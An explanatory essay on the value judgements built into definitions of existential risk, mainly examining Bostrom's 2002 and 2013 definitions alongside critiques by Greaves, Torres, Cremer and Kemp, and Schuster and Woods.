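# Value judgements in the definition of existential risk

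## What is an existential risk, and what is the dispute about its definition?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will end early or permanently lose most of its potential. Researchers discuss it mainly in connection with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002, with a definition that covers both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the lasting loss of its potential. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but judging that humanity has lost its potential requires some idea of which futures would have been worth having, and people disagree about that.

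### The basic terms

Suppose a laboratory is working on a dangerous virus. The chance that the virus escapes and kills everyone is an existential risk. If it does kill everyone, that is an existential catastrophe and also human extinction. But the virus might instead kill most people and leave the survivors permanently at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. Humanity would still exist, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wants the term "existential catastrophe" to cover this case too. Greaves also wants it to cover a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

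If the virus kills a tenth of the world's population and the rest recover, that is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Definitions of "global catastrophic risk" differ on how severe the harm must be. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, collects several versions, from "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" to the death of about 10% of humanity or comparable harm. None of these requires the damage to be permanent.

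Specialists mix the terms up too. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a model that gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This figure is presumably the chance of extinction itself, not the chance of a risk of extinction, since any global pandemic carries at least some tiny risk of extinction.

Even "extinction" needs careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. She also does not think it matters if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolves into another species with the same capacities for thought and feeling. Her best version of an extinction-based definition therefore refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than to *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds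 no clear agreement on what "humanity" means in discussions of human extinction, and argues that the answer is closely connected to what we value about human beings.

### Facts, values and theories of value

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between descriptive and evaluative definitions. Only evaluative definitions require us to judge something good or bad in order to apply them. For example, "dandelion" is descriptive, because gardeners with different tastes can use botany to agree on whether a plant is one. "Weed" is evaluative, because whether a plant is a weed depends on whether it spoils the garden. A gardener who puts dandelion leaves in her salad may not consider the plant a weed, while her neighbour may, even if they agree on every botanical fact.

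Greaves counts a definition as purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. "The last human being dies before the year 2200" is descriptive, like the word "dandelion", while "humanity loses its chance of a desirable future" involves a value judgement, like the word "weed". Among existing definitions, she finds that only those in terms of premature extinction are purely descriptive.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that "lock in a single fundamentalist religion". A devout member of that religion could accept Ord's definition and still deny that such a world is a catastrophe, because she might think it fulfils humanity's potential.

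In moral philosophy, an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do.

Totalism is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If a world has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 10, then adding 1,000 people with a welfare of 6 each, without making the first group worse off, raises the total from 10,000 to 16,000. A totalist therefore thinks the larger world is better. Total utilitarianism adds that we ought to bring about the best outcome.

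On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If the second 1,000 people had never existed, nobody would have missed out, so creating them does not in itself improve the world. Some utilitarians agree. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that they "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and Beard and Torres quote him to show that totalism divides even utilitarians.

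Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that they are the chief one. The usual argument is that if humanity survives for long, most of the people who will ever live are still to come. People need not be totalists to find this persuasive, since a long future could also hold more art, science or friendship than a short one.

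Transhumanism is the view that using technology to radically change human nature can be good and should be possible. Transhumanists have in mind much longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps kinds of experience that people cannot now imagine. Some hope that humanity will give rise to "posthuman" successors.

### Three waves of research

People worried about the end of the world long before existential risk studies existed. In 1826 Mary Shelley published a novel about the last man alive. After 1945 scientists took up the subject in earnest. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that after a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could block the sun and starve the survivors. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified field, from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its development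 into three waves.

The first wave of work on existential risk was transhumanist. Earlier authors had mostly studied one danger at a time and focused on the deaths it would cause. Bostrom treated the dangers together, as ways of missing out on a future that could be far larger and better than the present. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared much of this outlook.

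Beard and Torres trace the wave to two sources, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Utilitarians were drawn by the number of people who could live in the future. Sagan had calculated that about 500 trillion people could still come to exist if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth. Bostrom assumed 10¹⁰ people around each of 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, and arrived at 10²³ people per century. Transhumanists added that these lives could be far better than ours. They also had a reason to study danger, because the technologies they hoped for could do great harm. Gene editing, for instance, might slow ageing but might also help someone build a deadly pathogen.

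Beard and Torres think these commitments held the field back, because most people do not share them and would find a field built on them absurd. This claim about public opinion is their own estimate, not a survey result.

The second wave came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its first concern was global poverty, and Ord had co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, partly under the influence of the philosopher Peter Singer. Some members then reasoned that if most people will live in the future, that might also be where they could do the most good. Nick Beckstead made this argument most fully in his doctoral thesis. The movement was not already committed to transhumanism, though Beard and Torres report that most of its members are utilitarians or lean that way. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that fit this outlook.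 It replaced "potential" with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

Effective altruism also brought money. According to Beard and Torres, it supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Greaves set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018. The movement was not the only influence. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Cambridge centre was founded by the cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

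The third wave is pluralist in both its ethics and its methods. It drew in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who doubted that tracing a catastrophe to a single cause is enough to understand it. On their approach, a volcanic eruption is only the hazard. Whether it destroys a civilisation also depends on how fragile the world's food supply is and how the loss of sunlight reaches it. Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, was an early figure in this wave, and a group at the Cambridge centre published an influential classification of this kind in 2018.

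Many third-wave writers reject the aim of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in philosophy and public policy, holds that an existential catastrophe is bad because of the harm to living people as humanity dies out, not because later generations would never exist. On her view, a disaster that kills everyone is not categorically worse than one that kills most people. Third-wave writers also use looser definitions, or simply write "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse".

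Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe, and they place themselves in its third wave. They warn that the waves are not cohesive schools, because many scholars have moved between them and the earlier waves continued after the later ones began. Their account stops in 2020, and the institutions have changed a good deal since then.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, was harsher in his final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, where he described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Both accounts come from the institute's side,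 and the closing statement does not link the closure to a dispute over values. The Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025.

The Cambridge centre still operates and is one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute describes the centre's subject as "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", without mentioning potential. The University of Chicago has an Existential Risk Laboratory, founded by the physicist Daniel Holz. According to the closing statement from Oxford, AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits are among those now pursuing the questions that the Future of Humanity Institute raised.

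### The dispute

Critics object that the standard definitions present the ideals of a small group as the interest of humanity. They think the definitions assume that full technological development is the goal, that more happy lives make a better world, and that humans should be free to become something else. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call the outlook behind these assumptions the "techno-utopian approach". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) had earlier criticised the wording of Bostrom's definition. Defenders reply that the concept exists to pick out the worst things that could happen, so it can hardly avoid a judgement about what is bad. They add that this judgement need not reflect only one group's ideals. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that many theories of value give enormous weight to even small reductions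 in existential risk. Beard and Torres partly agree with Bostrom about extinction. They think that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, although most do not give that wrong as much weight as utilitarians do.

The two sides often misunderstand each other because the question of whether the concept depends on contested values is ambiguous. It can be about which events count as existential catastrophes, how bad those events are, or how much priority preventing them deserves.

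Suppose an otherwise harmless infection leaves everyone infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more children are born, and humanity is extinct after a century or so. If "existential catastrophe" means premature extinction, then a totalist and a defender of a person-affecting view must both call this an existential catastrophe. They will disagree about how bad it is, because the totalist counts every happy life that would have followed, whereas her opponent counts mainly the grief and hardship of the last generation. If the term instead means the loss of most of the value of humanity's future, the totalist will still call the infection an existential catastrophe, but her opponent may not, since on his view there may be no such loss. Their values are the same under both definitions. Greaves makes the general point that, depending on the definition, people with different values will either agree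 about which events count and disagree about how bad they are, or disagree about which events count and agree about how bad they are. She sees no clear advantage in either arrangement.

The priority given to reducing existential risk depends on more than whether future people count. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive matter, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people matter too, it saves 500 million, more than 60,000 times as many. Two people who accept the larger figure can still disagree about whether to fund the project. One of them may distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast number, or think we owe more to people who are suffering now. Someone who cares only about the living may also support the project, if 8,000 lives are a good return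 for the money.

A contested value can therefore enter at one of these points without entering at the others. An author who appeals to totalism to show that existential risk deserves more money than malaria has not put totalism into the definition. A definition that mentions only extinction also does not make the argument for giving existential risk priority neutral. A critic who wants to show that the concept itself is partisan has to find the contested values in the wording that determines which events count as existential risks.

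## Which value judgements do Bostrom's two definitions contain?

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He revised this definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013. Neither one-sentence definition makes its values very clear. To find them, we have to look at the lists that follow, where Bostrom sorts existential risks into classes and explains which futures he has in mind.

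### The 2002 definition

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "potential", and Bostrom explains it in two different ways within a few pages.

Bostrom begins by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are global and "terminal", meaning that they either kill their victims or cripple them so badly that they can no longer live "the sort of life they aspire to". For a single person, his examples of terminal outcomes include severe brain injury and life imprisonment. On this account, how badly an outcome harms people depends on their own aims, so closing the roads does little harm to someone who never wanted to leave her village.

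Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity".
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything "we value".

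Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings to whom technology has given much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives. He defines crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but not bangs, in terms of posthumanity. The standard no longer depends on what people aspire to, so a world that could never become posthuman would be an existential disaster even if everyone in it lived well and wanted nothing else.

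One of Bostrom's crunches is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and stays in power through surveillance or mind control. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Many readers would call the novel's world a catastrophe because its rulers breed people for their jobs and drug them into contentment, but Bostrom lists it because such a regime might permanently keep humanity below a posthuman level. If people instead freely gave up further technology, and their descendants could never reverse the choice, theTESult would still be a crunch, even though the people who made the choice would be living the sort of life they wanted.

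Another crunch is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. Nobody need have done anything wrong, and nobody loses anything they had. Bostrom accordingly argues that we should not blame technology for existential risks, because failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. Without technology, he says, our chances of avoiding one would be "nil". He reaches this conclusion from his definition, not from evidence about how dangerous technology is. Someone who thinks a very long future of healthy village life would be a fine outcome has no reason to accept this conclusion.

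The classification also affects what Bostrom thinks we should do. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, which is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The village future therefore does not count as okay.

### Assumptions that Bostrom points out himself

Even the definition of bangs contains a value judgement, although whether intelligent life has died out is a factual question. Bostrom considers the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. He thinks this is unlikely to happen, but says that if it really were better not to exist, as the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued, we should not count the resulting extinction as an existential disaster. He calls the belief that being alive is not worse "an implicit assumption in the definition of Bangs", so only "erroneous" collective suicide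 is an existential risk. To decide whether a voluntary extinction was a bang, we would therefore need to know whether people were right to choose it, as well as what physically happened.

The most uncomfortable crunch Bostrom lists is "dysgenic" pressures. He suggests that advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. Over a long period, humans might evolve to become less intelligent but more fertile. He gives three reasons to doubt this. IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, although it was unsettled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Genetic engineering might soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence or health. Natural selection is probably too slow to have much effect before other developments make the question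 irrelevant. He also thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs.

These doubts are about whether the decline will happen, not whether it would be a disaster. The word "dysgenic" comes from eugenics and contains the judgement that some people's children make the species worse. Many people would see nothing disastrous in a population that was less intellectual than ours but just as happy and kind. The decline counts as a crunch only because such a population might never become posthuman. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticised Bostrom's classification but still listed a dysgenic decline in human intelligence as a possible global and lasting disaster.

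The definition of a shriek openly depends on values. Bostrom says we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is "desirable", though he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. In one such scenario, a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself vastly more intelligent, takes over, and shapes the posthuman world around its own selfish preferences.

In his next example, whether a future counts as an existential disaster depends on whose interests we consider. Many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would be "a major existential risk", because almost everyone alive today would be dead (unless life extension or the freezing of bodies had saved them). In a note he adds that,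 on this view, the world's 150,000 daily deaths are part of a potentially existential disaster already under way. If we do not give special weight to people who are now alive, the delay is not a catastrophe. Bostrom calls this a "profound axiological problem" and does not try to resolve it, so the 2002 definition leaves open whether one of the best futures he describes is a success or an existential disaster.

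### The 2013 definition

In the later paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Greaves thinks this is probably the most cited definition. She also points out that, strictly speaking, Bostrom defines only the risk, so we have to infer the definition of an existential catastrophe.

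Bostrom now defines the classes using technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A technologically mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. To count as mature, it only has to be able to develop and use these technologies easily and quickly if it decides to.

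The four classes correspond roughly to the old ones:

| 2002 | 2013 | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bangs | Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Extinction counts even if it would not be bad, and it need not be sudden |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | The missing goal is a level of capability, not a posthuman society |
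| Shrieks | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | The class now includes good beginnings that are bound to decay |
| Whimpers | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | Decay through competition mostly moves to flawed realisation |

Permanent stagnation could mean that civilisation collapses and never recovers, levels off below technological maturity, or keeps collapsing and recovering until humanity dies out. The "dysgenic" item partly reappears in a note, where Bostrom gives irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as one possible reason a civilisation might never recover.

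A flawed realisation is "dismal" if it achieves only a small part of the possible value, and "irremediable" if nobody can feasibly put it right. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience. It might be very rich, but there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. He also mentions worlds full of very happy minds that lack "some other crucial ingredient" of an excellent future. He does not say what the ingredient is, and people with different values would give different answers. In a note, he says that if helping wild animals is an important value, a technologically mature civilisation that failed to help them could be a flawed realisation. People who attach no importance to wild animals might not consider the same civilisation flawed.

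Bostrom is quite open about needing a standard of value. He writes that even "what is to be regarded as risky at all" depends on an evaluation. Someone advising a particular client might use that client's preferences. Bostrom instead wants an evaluation that is ethically correct, and since moral philosophers disagree about what that is, he adopts a simplified theory with three assumptions:

1. The lives of persons usually have significant positive value.
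2. Value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. If two lives are equally long and equally good, they have the same value whenever they take place, and whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what we do.

The third assumption conflicts with person-affecting views. Bostrom says that he could relax all three. He uses them mainly to explain how serious existential risks are, including in his calculations of how many people could live in the future. None of them appears in the definition. They also do not affect whether humanity has died out before technological maturity, or whether a civilisation has levelled off permanently.

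Value judgements can affect what counts as a flawed realisation. Suppose humanity reaches technological maturity and then irrevocably decides to remain on Earth, as a billion people with excellent lives, when it could have filled a thousand other planets with equally good ones. If value adds up across lives, this future contains about a thousandth of the value that was available, and it is dismally flawed. Someone who cares how good lives are, but not how many there are, would call it a success.

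### How Bostrom describes the concept

Bostrom says that "purely descriptive criteria" are enough to specify human extinction and permanent stagnation, but that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination need a value judgement. He concludes that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion" and compares it to the concept of democracy. We can see that a black hole is not a democracy without any political philosophy, but we may need some to decide whether a country is one if it holds regular elections while its government owns every newspaper. Similarly, he expects general agreement that it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers went unused, but much less agreement about futures that fundamentally transform human nature.

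He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. All premature extinctions count as existential catastrophes, even though some might be "relatively benign" on some theories of value. An existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. For example, permanent stagnation might be the better outcome if humanity were about to invent something that would certainly kill everyone.

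Suppose everyone decides, after careful thought, to stop having children, and humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. Suppose also that they are right to think their decision is for the best. Bostrom's 2002 definition would not count this as an existential disaster, but his later definition counts it as an existential catastrophe, though not a bad one. The change makes extinction easier to classify, because we no longer have to settle first whether life is worth living. But calling something an existential catastrophe no longer proves that we should prevent it, so we need a separate argument for that.

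Bostrom is right that two of the classes are purely descriptive, in the sense that we can apply them without judging anything good or bad. This is consistent with Greaves's finding that only definitions in terms of premature extinction are purely descriptive, because she is discussing complete definitions, and Bostrom's contains the word "desirable". But a value judgement can still be the reason for choosing a descriptive test. Suppose a school records every pupil who does not go to university as a failure. Anyone can check the records without making a value judgement, but a former pupil who is happy as a carpenter may well ask why the school chose that test. Critics can ask the same question about technological maturity, and the answer depends on whether failing to reach it would really be a loss.

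The one-sentence definition and the list of classes can also conflict. Suppose a civilisation levels off below technological maturity, and nothing it could have developed afterwards would have been desirable. This is permanent stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, according to the list of classes, but not according to the one-sentence definition, because no potential for *desirable* development has been lost. Bostrom seems to assume that such cases will not arise or will be rare, which is itself a judgement about what is valuable.

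### What changed, and what did not

In some ways the later definition is less transhumanist. Humanity had to become posthuman to avoid a crunch under the 2002 definition, but only has to acquire certain abilities to avoid stagnation under the 2013 one. People who could redesign their own biology but chose not to would therefore not count as stagnating.

People who refused ever to develop the ability would be. Bostrom also writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of our biological species match "what we have reason to value". On this definition, it need not be a loss if a different kind of being replaces *Homo sapiens*. People who value the human species for its own sake would disagree,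 so what looks like a clarification of terms already contains a contested value judgement.

The standard for what is desirable also changed. The 2002 paper mentioned the lives that people aspire to. In 2013 Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. He says that even if everyone agreed on a wish, there would still be a serious existential risk, because we might choose a future that is dismally flawed. So what humanity wants does not determine what is good for it. He adds that if we reasonably think an outcome might be terrible, we can treat it as an existential risk even if it would in fact be fine. This accommodates people who are unsure about their values, but it also means that we can disagree about whether something is an existential risk even when we know exactly what will happen.

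Bostrom also changed how he treated delay. In 2002 he took seriously the idea that a posthuman transition eighty years late could be an existential disaster. In 2013 he described a delay of several million years as "brief" if a civilisation then gradually spreads through the universe and makes good use of its resources. This fits the assumption that a life is worth the same whenever it takes place, but people who hoped to see the posthuman world themselves would still miss it.

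Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, compare the two definitions and conclude that, for Bostrom, the core of an existential catastrophe is failing to reach and keep technological maturity. There is good evidence for this. Posthumanity appeared in three of the four classes in 2002, whereas technological maturity appears in all four in 2013. Even "premature" extinction means extinction before technological maturity, so if humanity flourished for a hundred million years without reaching it and then died out, its extinction would count as premature.

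But their reading is not quite right. They call failure to attain technological maturity the "original definition" of existential risk, although the 2002 definition refers to posthumanity. They also say that, for Bostrom, anything short of the full exploitation of available matter is a failure. He hopes that humanity will eventually use most of the resources it can reach, but technological maturity requires only the ability to do so. A civilisation of unconscious machines could stay technologically mature for billions of years and still count as an existential catastrophe under his definition. Bostrom wants humanity to become powerful and then to use its power well. The second requirement is the part of his definition that depends most openly on values.

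### Torres's objections to the wording

In two articles from early 2015, Torres criticised the wording of Bostrom's definition. The main targets were the 2002 paper and a diagram in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The 2013 paper had already dealt with some of these objections.

Torres asks what "intelligent life" means, and whether it would survive if humans died out in a long volcanic winter but chimpanzees did not. In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which seems to exclude chimpanzees.

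The objection to "potential" is more serious. Torres observes that an anarcho-primitivist might think that life will fulfil its potential when people return to hunting and gathering, while others might measure progress by happiness instead of economic output. Torres argues that no facts could settle such disputes. The 2013 paper does not resolve this. Bostrom added the word "desirable", which shows that a value judgement is necessary but does not specify which one. Technological maturity gives a clearer test, but the primitivist's ideal world automatically fails it.

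Torres also thinks "permanent" is too strong. If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not be permanent, so the disaster would not be existential. Bostrom kept the word in 2013. He explained that a "never-ending" series of collapses need not literally last forever, but he was describing a series that ends in extinction, not recovery. His view of delays suggests why he might accept that result, at least for shorter interruptions. If most of the future's value lies far ahead, a late recovery can still save most of it.

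Another objection concerns human extinction itself. Torres imagines that scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and the copies become superintelligent, kill every human, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. By Bostrom's 2002 definition this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. The problem remains in the 2013 definition, because the copies count as "humanity". We could call their future a flawed realisation, but only if we judge that it lacks most of the value it could have had. If value is the sum of good lives, and the copies have enough of them, that judgement is hard to justify.

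The remaining complaints are mostly about the diagram, which places risks on a grid by scope and severity. Torres objects that:

- The scale for scope mixes space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people a risk affects at one moment, while "transgenerational" describes how long the effects last. An inherited mutation can begin with one person and affect her descendants for generations. Bostrom's 2013 diagram still has this problem.
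- Some "terminal" disasters are survivable, although the diagram contrasts "terminal" with "endurable". Bostrom fixed this in 2013 by replacing "terminal" with "crushing".
- "Imperceptible" harms are a kind of endurable harm and should not have their own category. Bostrom kept the category, but he defines endurable harms as significant ones, so the two do not overlap as he uses the words.

Torres tentatively suggests defining an existential risk as a threat to "our current population or any future population that we care about" to solve the Problem of Bad Extinction. The murderous copies would then cause an existential catastrophe, because they destroy the current population. If humans gradually evolved into a wiser and kinder species, that would not be an existential catastrophe, provided we would be glad to have such successors. This definition relies on values even more openly than Bostrom's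 does, and it does not specify who "we" are. A transhumanist might care about digital minds that a primitivist would be happy to see disappear, so they could both use Torres's definition and still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

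## Why would falling short of full technological development be a catastrophe?

Bostrom considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to human extinction. But if humanity only stops developing its technology, people go on living, perhaps very well, so we need an argument for calling this a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper argues both that technology can be turned into value and that it keeps our options open while we are unsure what is valuable.

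### From capability to value

A civilisation with mature technology could do much more with each unit of matter and energy. It could also gather far more of both by settling space, and use them to create things of value, such as "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Bostrom concludes that permanently losing the chance of technological maturity is "a prima facie enormous loss", meaning that it looks like one unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

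Some of the steps are predictions about technology and others are judgements about what is good:

| Step | Kind of claim | How someone might reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mature technology uses resources far more efficiently | Empirical | The gains might run out early |
| Mature technology gives access to far more resources | Empirical | Settling other stars might prove impossible |
| Resources can support many more good lives | Both | Digital minds might not be conscious, or very long lives might not be good |
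| More good lives make the future much better | Evaluative | It might matter how good lives are, not how many there are |
| A mature civilisation would probably use its powers well | Both | It might use them for war or oppression |
| A good future can be a catastrophe if a far better one was possible | Evaluative | A good future might be good enough |

Bostrom does not explicitly state the last two steps when he gives the argument, but the argument needs them. Mature technology *could* produce great value, as he says, but it could also produce great misery, so losing the chance to develop it is a loss only if the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones.

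A newly mature civilisation would start with one planet and perhaps a few of its neighbours. Since it could not expand faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Bostrom infers that how efficiently the civilisation uses its resources later matters far more than how well it lives at first. The best plan might even be to save most of its energy until the universe is colder, when some computations would need less energy. He says a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth a slight gain in long-run efficiency.

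Calling it a catastrophe to fall short of full technological development makes sense if value increases with the resources people use. But a friendship does not become twice as good when the friends have twice as much energy. More energy could support more friendships, though people disagree about whether that would make the future better.

Bostrom also has an argument for people who see no value in creating extra lives. Members of a mature civilisation might live indefinitely, as software or in bodies that doctors can always repair, and how much life each could have would depend on the resources they controlled. He makes this point about flawed realisation, but it applies to stagnation too, since people in a stagnant world would miss much longer lives. The argument assumes that life stays worth living for thousands or millions of years. It also gives no reason to regret stagnation on behalf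 of people who would have died before the technology arrived.

### A contented society on Earth

Suppose that a few centuries from now, a billion people live on Earth in peace. Nobody is poor, the courts are fair, and most people die in their nineties after full lives. They write music, study the stars, bring up children and look after the forests. Their technology is a little better than ours, and they see no reason to develop it further. They never settle other planets, redesign their bodies or build superintelligent machines. Humanity lives like this for a billion years, until the Sun makes Earth too hot for life.

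By the 2013 definition, this is permanent stagnation, of the kind that Bostrom calls "plateauing", and therefore an existential catastrophe.

The size of the loss is less obvious than Bostrom's figures make it seem. His most cautious estimate of the loss from an existential catastrophe is 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, which assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. But the contented society includes all of those lives, so this estimate only shows what we would lose if humanity died out soon. To show that the contented society has also lost something enormous, Bostrom has to appeal to space settlement, digital minds or lives much better than the ones these people lead.

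The contented society also doesn't seem to fit his account of severity. He says all four classes of existential catastrophe involve "crushing" harm, which he defines as death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". Nobody in the contented society dies early, and their quality of life is better than ours and low only compared with what they might have had. By that standard, a healthy ninety-year-old would also be suffering a drastic reduction in quality of life if future medicine could have kept her young for a million years.

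Bostrom could object that such a society would never last. He thinks that the longer a plateau continues, the more likely it is to end, either in further progress or in collapse. He suggests that one might persist under a global regime that blocks new technology, perhaps using constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but mainly because of the tyranny. The contented society is a useful example because it has no tyranny, which leaves only the missing technology to judge.

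In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) find it astonishing that anyone would count such a future as a failure. They sum up Bostrom's position as "To just be okay is not okay". They also question the word "plateau". Picasso supposedly said, after seeing the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, "We have invented nothing". Schuster and Woods point out that we do not think less of the paintings for having been made with simple tools. A society's art and moral understanding could keep developing after its technology stopped. They add that nobody has yet explored what much wider education in art and the environment could do for a society.

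Schuster and Woods charge that Bostrom treats remaining human as the ultimate failure. This fits his 2002 definition better than his 2013 one, which only requires certain abilities. But the contented society never acquires those abilities, so it also fails under the 2013 definition. In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods write that they see "no obligation to prioritize transhuman transcendence" over the relationships of care that people already have.

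Bostrom's test for stagnation is descriptive, so people who admire the contented society and people who find it dull can agree that it never reaches technological maturity. But they could agree just as easily on the results of many other tests. For example, we could say that a civilisation stagnates if it never abolishes slavery. By that test, an empire of slaveholders spread across a thousand galaxies would be stagnant and the contented society would not.

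Bostrom uses technological maturity as his test because he thinks that capability leads to value. Without that argument, the test still identifies which civilisations have the most advanced technology, but it gives us no reason to call it a catastrophe when others fall short.

### Changing human nature

Suppose a civilisation masters space travel and automated industry but makes sure nobody can ever alter human biology. It has most of the resources that the argument from capability relies on, but Bostrom still thinks this might be an existential catastrophe. He needs a further premise about human nature to reach that conclusion.

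His broad definition of "humanity" supports only the modest claim that it need not be a disaster if our descendants become a different species. It is a much stronger claim that it might be a disaster if they could never do so. That is plausible only if some posthuman lives would be so much better than the best human ones that missing out on them would be comparable to extinction.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) suggests that posthumans, besides living longer and being more intelligent, might control their own emotions and perhaps have entirely new senses. Bostrom thinks individuals should decide for themselves whether to use the technology, and parents should normally decide for their children. He calls his opponents "bioconservatives".

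The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Transhumanism* (2004) that political equality rests on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people transform themselves into something superior, they may claim superior rights, and the citizens of poor countries will probably be left behind. He also thinks that our good qualities depend on our bad ones, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. He concludes that we cannot predict what will happen if we change one trait.

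Bostrom replies that some people can gain moral status without others losing it. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and they could extend it to posthumans too. Peace also doesn't depend on everyone having the same abilities. The tallest 90% of people could already band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this. Bostrom also expects a continuous range of more and less enhanced people rather than two separate species.

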